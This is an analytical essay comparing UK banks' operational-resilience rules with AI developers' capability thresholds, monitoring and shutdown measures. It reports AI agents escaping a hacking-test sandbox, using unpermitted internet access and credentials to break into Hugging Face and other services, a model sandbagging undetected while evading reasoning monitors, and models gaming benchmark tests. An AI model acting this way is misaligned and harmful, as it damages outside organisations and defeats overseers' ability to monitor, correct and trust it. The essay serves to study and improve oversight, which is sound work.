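A firm's claim that it can recover from anything is the most worrying of these, because the PRA wants firms to test some scenarios they cannot withstand. A firm that has found none has probably not made its tests hard enough.

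### Criticisms and replies

The FCA's complaints give some support to critics who fear that compliance will become paperwork. Before TSB moved its systems, its executives assembled a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready, but the board still didn't learn that the two data centers had never been tested together. A longer self-assessment could likewise leave a board without the information it most needs.

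The documents can lead to real work, and the backups and standby data centers suggest that they have. Written claims also give supervisors something to challenge. The FCA could question the firms that said they could recover from anything because those firms had to put the claim in writing and show how they had tested it. But this works only if supervisors read the documents skeptically and insist on seeing the tests.

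A second criticism is that firms choose their own tolerances and so have a reason to choose generous ones. Regulators rely on supervisors to challenge poor choices, and the 2026 review shows why this is needed. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026) notes that some firms had not set distinct tolerances for harm to consumers and harm to markets. A firm that uses one tolerance for both could choose a limit that protects the market but comes too late for its customers. Outsiders can't easily catch such mistakes while the tolerances stay private.

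It is harder to assess whether the rules are worth their cost. A standby data center or a second cloud provider is expensive and may sit idle for years. The FCA argues that investing in resilience supports long-term growth. Failure is expensive too, and in the TSB case redress and fines alone came to more than £81 million. But we can't judge from one disaster whether the spending is worthwhile across a whole industry. That would require estimating how many serious outages the rules have prevented or shortened, and nobody has a comparison group for doing so.

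The most fundamental objection is that time limits, the regime's central measure, miss errors in a service that keeps running. They also miss damage that outlasts an outage. TSB's troubles in 2018 included data breaches as well as lost access, and restoring access does not make exposed information private again. The Treasury Committee's total of 803 hours would not capture this harm.

The PRA treats unreliable data as a breach of tolerance, which partly answers the objection, but this helps only once someone has noticed the error. Until then, nobody starts the recovery plan, so a two-hour limit protects customers no better than a two-day one.

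## How do AI developers' capability thresholds work, and how have they held up?

To set a capability threshold, a developer works out how a model could help cause a catastrophe and how capable the model would have to be. It then tests new models and adds safeguards if one reaches that level. In August 2026 a threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow work on Astra, a model that might have been able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. But developers often struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind, has also dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards fall behind.

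### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is about the same threshold that Anthropic set in 2023. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

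OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a plausible chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability closely enough to show how near the danger is.
- The harm could be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- The risk is "net new," meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
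- The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable." Once the outcome occurs, people either suffer immediately or are bound to suffer because no feasible remedy exists.

Three kinds of ability met these criteria in 2025: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

The last criterion sets these risks apart from a bank outage. A bank usually has some hours between the start of an outage and intolerable harm, and the UK rules are about using those hours well. OpenAI concentrates on outcomes that leave little or no time for repair, which helps explain why its framework emphasizes prevention so heavily. However, the criterion describes the final outcome, not the failure that leads to it. A model might give a terrorist dangerous advice months before anyone releases a weapon, and the developer or the police could still act in that time.

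OpenAI moved some other dangers out of the tracked group. It now handles political persuasion through its usage rules, because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It put nuclear weapons in a separate group for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. That group also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities but has not given them High and Critical thresholds.

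### What High and Critical mean

Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
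| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

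A High rating requires strong security while OpenAI develops the model, mainly to prevent theft. If the rating is for weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against the model acting without permission when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI had not specified them when it published version 2. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

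One critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical models, and points out that the framework sets no level of assurance. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define how small the remaining risk must be or how sure the company must be that it is that small. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same safeguards kept OpenAI's promise.

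### Deciding whether a model has crossed

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. Its testers try to draw out the model's full capabilities, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more from the same model.

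One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment it takes to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how that scientists pick up in a laboratory. OpenAI set the warning score at 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra passed the warning score on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

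The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it examines a second report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or their appointee decides. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

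The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This clause is a concession to competition, and Anthropic later made a larger one.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, much as OpenAI's does. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to persuasion, a risk OpenAI had removed from its framework five months earlier. Developers can use the same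 method but disagree about which dangers need a threshold.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's original promise to pause was the strictest kind of if-then commitment. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and explained what had and hadn't worked.

Parts of the policy had worked. Anthropic credited it with leading its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and governments had begun to require them.

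Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models came to know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, since someone who can answer questions about viruses may still be unable to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added the safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

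The other problem was one of collective action. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help protect models by the time they became very dangerous, but politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. And if Anthropic alone paused, its competitors would be free to continue.

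Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds two kinds of public document:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security and other safety work. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public.
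- Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They also cover gaps between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development "even if not required" by the policy. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

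Freedom to pause, which any company already has, is much weaker than a promise to pause. The obvious objection to the revision is that a commitment should bind a company even when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic loosened its commitment before it reached the levels where the hardest requirements would have applied. Competitors and governments may now expect other companies to loosen their promises in the same way, which would make each promise less useful as a basis for cooperation.

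The case for the revision is that the old promise was impossible to keep and would have failed anyway. If a threshold was ambiguous, a company could have declared that it had not crossed it, and outsiders could not easily have proved otherwise. Karnofsky saw broad political appeal in conditional promises, but that appeal lasts only while everyone can tell whether the condition holds. Anthropic is more candid in the new policy about what it can't do alone, and the Risk Reports could reveal weaknesses that a simple statement of compliance would hide. The reports resemble the self-assessments in which UK banks list the scenarios they could not withstand, except that a bank must also give a timetable for repairs and answer to a supervisor.

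### Astra: a threshold in use

OpenAI's experience with Astra is the best test so far of a top-level threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

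OpenAI tightened security around Astra, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company voluntarily informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

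The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents, which did not include Astra, had compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the incident and Astra's test results. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other projects could not resume until they met the new security requirements. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

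This makes it hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved by itself. OpenAI later dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, so training may have stopped more because of a failure that had already happened than because of a forecast of danger. The threshold's effects are clearest in the extra restrictions on Astra from 7 August and the decision to strengthen its safeguards before release.

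OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time one of its models had received that rating. The evidence came from several kinds of test, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

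The company's experts also tested Astra on widely used, well-protected software and watched without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a web browser's protective barrier, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses. They asked it to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

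The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other. The Critical threshold requires success against "many hardened" systems, and although people could reasonably have disagreed about whether Astra had shown this, OpenAI chose the reading that required it to do more work.

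Astra came out on 3 September, two days after the designation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organizations would get it first, followed within days by paying users and outside developers. Only a small group of testers received its most advanced cyber abilities. When tested with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulated test with tempting targets near the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, the older model tried to break into those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that can stop the model if it appears to be acting without permission, and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

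It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The company strengthened its safeguards during development, as a Critical rating requires. It didn't halt all work on Astra in August, but the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the company could argue that its new requirements did so. That argument is difficult to check because OpenAI does not appear to have published a general standard for Critical models before the release.

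The promised update also came late, if it has come at all. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this more than three weeks after Astra's release.

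### What the thresholds achieved

OpenAI had written down which cyber abilities would make a model dangerous well before it had such a model, so it did not have to start by debating them when Astra's results came in. Within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, the company had told the public and begun to restrict the model's use. A company without a threshold could have done the same, but its managers could more easily have explained the results away when a valuable product was nearly finished.

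Publishing the thresholds also lets outsiders object. Anyone can compare the framework's wording with OpenAI's evidence, ask why Irregular's results differed, or notice that the update was late.

Thresholds also have an advantage when the harm would be irreversible. A limit on the damage from a failure does little good if the first failure could be a pandemic. If a developer detects a dangerous capability in time, it can keep the model from people who would misuse it.

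### Why a crossing is hard to detect

AI developers can't measure a model's danger as directly as a bank can time an outage, and the tests they use instead quickly stop being informative. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to decide whether models were High in cybersecurity because recent models scored too well for the results to be useful. It was considering retiring two of its four tests for High ability in biology for the same reason.

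A developer that replaces a test still has to decide where to set the new threshold. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level while assessing Astra. In one, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve in a laboratory. The company acknowledged that this poses no direct threat to people, but thinks a more advanced form of the same skill could help someone design a pathogen. It said the warning scores for all three tests were difficult to set, and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to choose them. Astra scored below all three thresholds, which is some evidence that it isn't Critical in biology, but that evidence is only as good as the guess about how performance on the tests relates to the ability to make a biological weapon.

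Flaws in a test can also make its results misleading. In an older biology test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target and was not told how many would. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models had inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true."

The ability to automate AI research may be the hardest to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for this ability, but warned that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, Anthropic began publishing reports on the risk that its strongest models might sabotage the company's work.

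OpenAI's equivalent has drawn sharper criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too high, since it requires research to run five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's uses a factor of two. OpenAI also leaves key terms undefined, such as how much better a new "generation" must be and how long "several months" lasts. Three months at five times the 2024 speed would already produce fifteen months' worth of progress. An AI agent that surpasses human research scientists would also meet OpenAI's definition, and this could happen sooner, but the company would have to decide what counts as surpassing them.

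The critique proposes a replacement that an independent body could check. METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and OpenAI would halt when that length passed two months. This would be clearer than the present wording, but it would require realistic tasks that take skilled people months. Such tasks are slow and expensive to produce, and models could become too capable for them to measure, as has happened with other tests.

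A more serious problem would arise if a model deliberately did badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. The result weakens an important check on the scores, though it does not show that Astra sandbags without such pressure. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra obeyed safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging by using test methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The upper estimate would be safer, but a company that used it consistently might have to treat many harmless models as dangerous.

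### The reward for not crossing

This uncertainty leaves room for judgment, and the developer making it has a financial interest in the answer. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product, slow research and force the company to restrict its best features, while a result just below the threshold has none of these effects. Without lying, the company can run fewer tests, respond to a disappointing result by raising the score that triggers a warning, or give itself the benefit of the doubt.

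Astra is evidence that a developer will sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold, even when doing so has drawbacks. But cybersecurity is an unusual case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a crucial source of revenue. Those customers can infer from a Critical rating that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws. A rating for helping novices make biological weapons would have no such commercial benefit, so OpenAI's openness about Astra may not predict how a company would act if its model crossed that threshold.

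Outside checks are uneven. Irregular tested Astra's cyber abilities, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its knowledge of biology. But the critique of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold found that no outside evaluators had assessed that ability in GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement. Axios reported that other AI models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. This doesn't prove the rating wrong, but an independent assessor would want to examine it.

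Outsiders can find it hard even to learn who makes these assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### What happens after a safeguard fails

Most of the effort in a safety framework goes into deciding which safeguards a model needs and whether they are good enough, with much less going into planning what the developer will do if they aren't. OpenAI does plan for some failures. Its framework requires security staff to be on call at all hours, provides a fast track for urgent decisions, and commits the company to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working.

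OpenAI's framework also comes close to describing a harm limit. To justify a release, OpenAI may argue that if a model does help a malicious user, monitors can catch the person before the misuse reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm" and "within an acceptable time frame." A UK bank has to consider the same two quantities when it sets an impact tolerance, and it must put a figure on at least the time. The framework gives no figure for either, so a test of the monitors can show how often they catch misuse but not whether they catch it soon enough.

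Version 2 also gave lower priority to "safety drills" in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is good at showing that a safeguard can fail, but a drill would show whether the right person gets the alert, has the authority to shut off access, and knows whom to warn.

Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of difficult requests. OpenAI relies on filters and monitors to deal with the other 8.5%, but each of these layers will miss some too. Under its framework, OpenAI judges whether the combined protection is sufficient for release. To set a harm limit, it would instead have to assume that one dangerous request had passed every layer, and decide how much the user could be allowed to do before someone stopped them.

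## What would an impact tolerance for an AI developer look like?

A harm limit, the AI counterpart to an impact tolerance, would cap how long a model can keep doing harm after a safeguard fails, how many outside people and systems it can affect, and how much of the damage can be irreversible. No developer appears to have published one. OpenAI has come closest. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it set response times for alerts. But those times start when a monitor detects a problem, which may be long after the harm begins.

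### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and no person had told them to attack anyone. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

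In a technical report in August, OpenAI published a dated record of what its staff saw and did:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorized communication between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
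| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
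| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work that uses the research model and its relatives |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI (2026) added in late July that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

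Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. It publicly disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, when neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

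OpenAI had three earlier chances to intervene, and missed each for a different reason. In May, a team saw the behavior, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how significant it was. In June, the alert worked, but the staff who received it let the test continue. On 5 July, staff acted, but OpenAI restarted its tests two days later without understanding how far the agents had gone. In its report, the company accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

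A written harm limit might have made the most difference on 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge whether strange behavior was serious in a hacking test, which is partly meant to elicit such behavior. If OpenAI had decided beforehand which agent actions would require stopping a test, the staff would have had a rule to apply. In August, OpenAI was still developing triggers to define which behaviors staff must escalate and how they should respond.

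### Translating the financial rules

Most parts of the UK regime have a plausible counterpart for AI developers. The middle column below lists these counterparts, which are extrapolations from the financial rules. The last column lists OpenAI's closest existing practices.

| UK financial rule | Possible counterpart for an AI developer | Nearest existing practice at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Important business service | A safety function that outsiders depend on, such as monitoring or shutdown | Several layers of protection, including isolation and monitoring |
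| Impact tolerance | A harm limit covering time, reach and reversibility | Response times for alerts, with no limit on total harm |
| Mapping | A record of the staff, systems, suppliers and permissions behind each safety function | A central system that tracks research work involving models |
| Severe but plausible scenario | A serious failure that the developer must be able to contain within its harm limit | Teams of models that try to break through the company's isolation |
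| Self-assessment approved by the board | A document listing the limits, the tests, the failures and the planned repairs | Reviews by the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee |
| "Lessons learned" exercise | The same exercise after every failure or near miss | A public technical report on the July incident |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's layers of protection. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes four of them. OpenAI trains models to behave as intended, isolates them from systems they don't need, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what they do so that it can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. OpenAI therefore assumes that safeguards will sometimes fail. A financial regulator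 would then ask how much harm the remaining layers are allowed to let through.

Mapping may be the easiest part to copy. A map of the monitoring function would list the detectors, the computing power they need, the people on call and the permissions those people need to stop a test. It would also show where two safeguards could fail together. In July, agents read secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for sensors used by the company's security monitoring tool, so an intruder in the research systems could have threatened the tool meant to detect intruders.

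A developer also needs to know which models are running, because it can't stop one it has lost track of. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped. Six days later, the company found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down too. OpenAI has since built the central system in the table. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this system as connecting every research workload in which a model produces output.

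### Which service should the limit protect?

A bank begins by listing its important business services. For an AI developer, the obvious candidate is the model service that customers use, such as ChatGPT. It fits the financial definition almost word for word, and hours offline are easy to count. A long outage could do serious damage if hospitals or businesses came to rely on the model, and banks that use AI may need to account for that risk in their own tolerances.

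But a limit on customer outages would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or the function or availability of its products. The incident would therefore not have breached such a limit, even though agents were running code on another company's servers. The limit could also make a dangerous failure worse. Switching a model off may be the fastest way to contain the failure, but managers who have promised customers near-constant service have a reason to hesitate.

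Another candidate is the set of safety functions that must keep working while a model runs:

- Monitoring detects harmful or unauthorized behavior.
- Isolation keeps a model away from the internet and from systems it has no permission to use.
- Shutdown lets staff stop a model quickly.
- Weight protection prevents anyone from copying the model and running it elsewhere.

UK regulators would probably object that these are internal functions, like a bank's payroll, which no outsider uses. Hugging Face didn't use OpenAI's monitoring either, but it depended on that monitoring as people in a valley depend on the dam above them. So the financial definition would need to change from services that outsiders use to functions they rely on, whether or not they know it.

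A developer controls its safety functions, so it can decide how long each may be out of action before the model must stop. OpenAI has effectively done this for shutdown. If Control Room itself fails, the company's systems stop model output automatically, which means OpenAI tolerates almost no time without a working off switch. It had no such rule for monitoring in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its major training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. Those monitors did not run on the hacking tests involved in the incident, yet the tests went ahead, whereas a bank that had lost a comparable function would have started timing the outage against its impact tolerance.

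The weakness of this candidate is that a limit on downtime would not catch a safety function that fails while it is running. A monitor may run all day and still miss the one action that matters, much as a bank can process every payment on time using false account balances.

The remaining candidate is the outside systems that a model could damage, such as a power network, a hospital's records or a company like Hugging Face. This comes closest to what the public cares about, and it resembles the FCA's approach, which sets a tolerance by the harm to a firm's clients. However, a developer cannot map every organization its models might reach, and it usually can't repair their systems. In July, Hugging Face had to do most of its own repairs. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its computer clusters.

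A developer could base its tolerances on both safety functions and outside systems. It would treat the functions as the services it must keep working, and use the likely damage to outside systems to decide how long each function may fail. Banks already work this way when they set the tolerance for a payment service by the harm to people who can't make payments. For catastrophic risk, safety functions and outside systems are both a better basis for a tolerance than customer outages, because they concern people who never chose to use the model.

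### Time, reach and reversibility

A bank can often express its tolerance in hours alone, since an outage of a given length tends to do roughly predictable damage. An AI developer would need at least three measures:

- Time is how long the model can act harmfully, from its first harmful action until it can do no more damage.
- Reach is how many people, organizations or systems it can affect in that time.
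- Reversibility is how much of the damage someone can repair, and how quickly.

An impact tolerance for an AI developer needs more than a time limit because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. One agent that spends a day inside one computer may do less damage than a thousand agents that each spend a minute inside a different computer. Reversibility also matters, for the same reason that the FCA distinguishes ordinary harm from harm that customers can't easily recover from. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials but could not undo the copying of its private code.

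As a hypothetical example, a developer might combine these measures by deciding that an agent that gets out of a test must be unable to do further harm after one hour, must not affect more than one outside organization, and must cause no damage that the organization can't repair within a day. The July incident would have exceeded all three limits. Twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the start of containment. The agents entered accounts on four services besides Hugging Face and copied private material that nobody can make private again.

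To choose the number of hours, a developer could borrow the PRA's method of imagining longer and longer failures until the harm becomes unacceptable. The July record provides real timings for this exercise. The agents reached the internet early on 8 July. The next day, they took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July, a little over three days after getting online. A one-day limit would therefore have protected both Modal's customer and Hugging Face, while a three-day limit would have protected only Hugging Face, and by only a few hours.

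Those figures apply only to the models of July 2026. A bank's two-hour tolerance can remain sensible for a long time because rent falls due at the same intervals every year. But a more capable model might do in one hour what these agents did in three days, so a developer would have to shorten its limit as its models became faster or as it ran more of them together.

### How a harm limit differs from a risk tolerance

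The closest published idea to an impact tolerance is a risk tolerance, which also sets a maximum in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should set one by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity over a period of time. For example, a developer might limit the yearly probability of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer could describe a harmful event and quantify only its probability. The paper's example is no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

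The precedent is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would make such a number usable by turning it into pairs of thresholds, one for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for how well the safeguards work. If a model exceeds the danger threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching level, or development has to wait. This keeps the if-then form of existing safety frameworks but ties it to an explicit amount of risk.

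A harm limit does not depend on how likely a failure is. Suppose one developer's safeguards fail once in a hundred years on average, and each failure causes $10 billion in damage. Another developer's safeguards fail every year, but each failure causes only $100 million in damage. Average annual damage is $100 million in both cases, so a risk tolerance based on that average would treat them alike. A harm limit of $1 billion per failure would rule out the first developer's arrangements and allow the second's.

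A harm limit is more useful when nobody can estimate the probability of a failure. Airlines can estimate this from decades of flight records, but OpenAI described the July incident as unprecedented, so any estimate of its probability in June would have been mostly guesswork. The company could still have measured how long its staff took to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it.

But a harm limit gives a developer no reason to make failures less frequent. A company could have a small incident every week and never exceed the limit, just as a bank can have a string of outages that each end within its tolerance. A risk tolerance counts those incidents, and it also covers disasters that no one could interrupt, where the only protection is to make them less likely. The two limits would work best together. For instance, one of the thresholds that Campos and colleagues propose for safeguards could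 be the share of escapes that a developer stops within an hour.

They found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. OpenAI has since used figures that look similar. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with EU and Californian rules in mind, defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Those figures are far lower than the ones in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explains in the newer document that the two may define catastrophic risk differently because they serve different purposes.

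OpenAI uses both sets of figures to identify which risks are serious enough to manage. They are not harm limits, because they do not set a point by which its staff must have stopped a failure. If $1 billion in damage were the limit, OpenAI would have had no obligation to stop the agents in July.

### The response times OpenAI set

OpenAI announced its new response times on 18 August 2026, in the same post that explained why it had slowed some of its training. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

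Under the new pause rule, a test stops after an alert unless the people on call can show that the alert was wrong. On 27 June, the test continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but tests will no longer continue when staff are unsure about an alert. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

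OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, although the figure varies widely between tasks. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators that use more computing power. Banks face a similar expense when they build a standby data center, except that monitoring uses resources every day.

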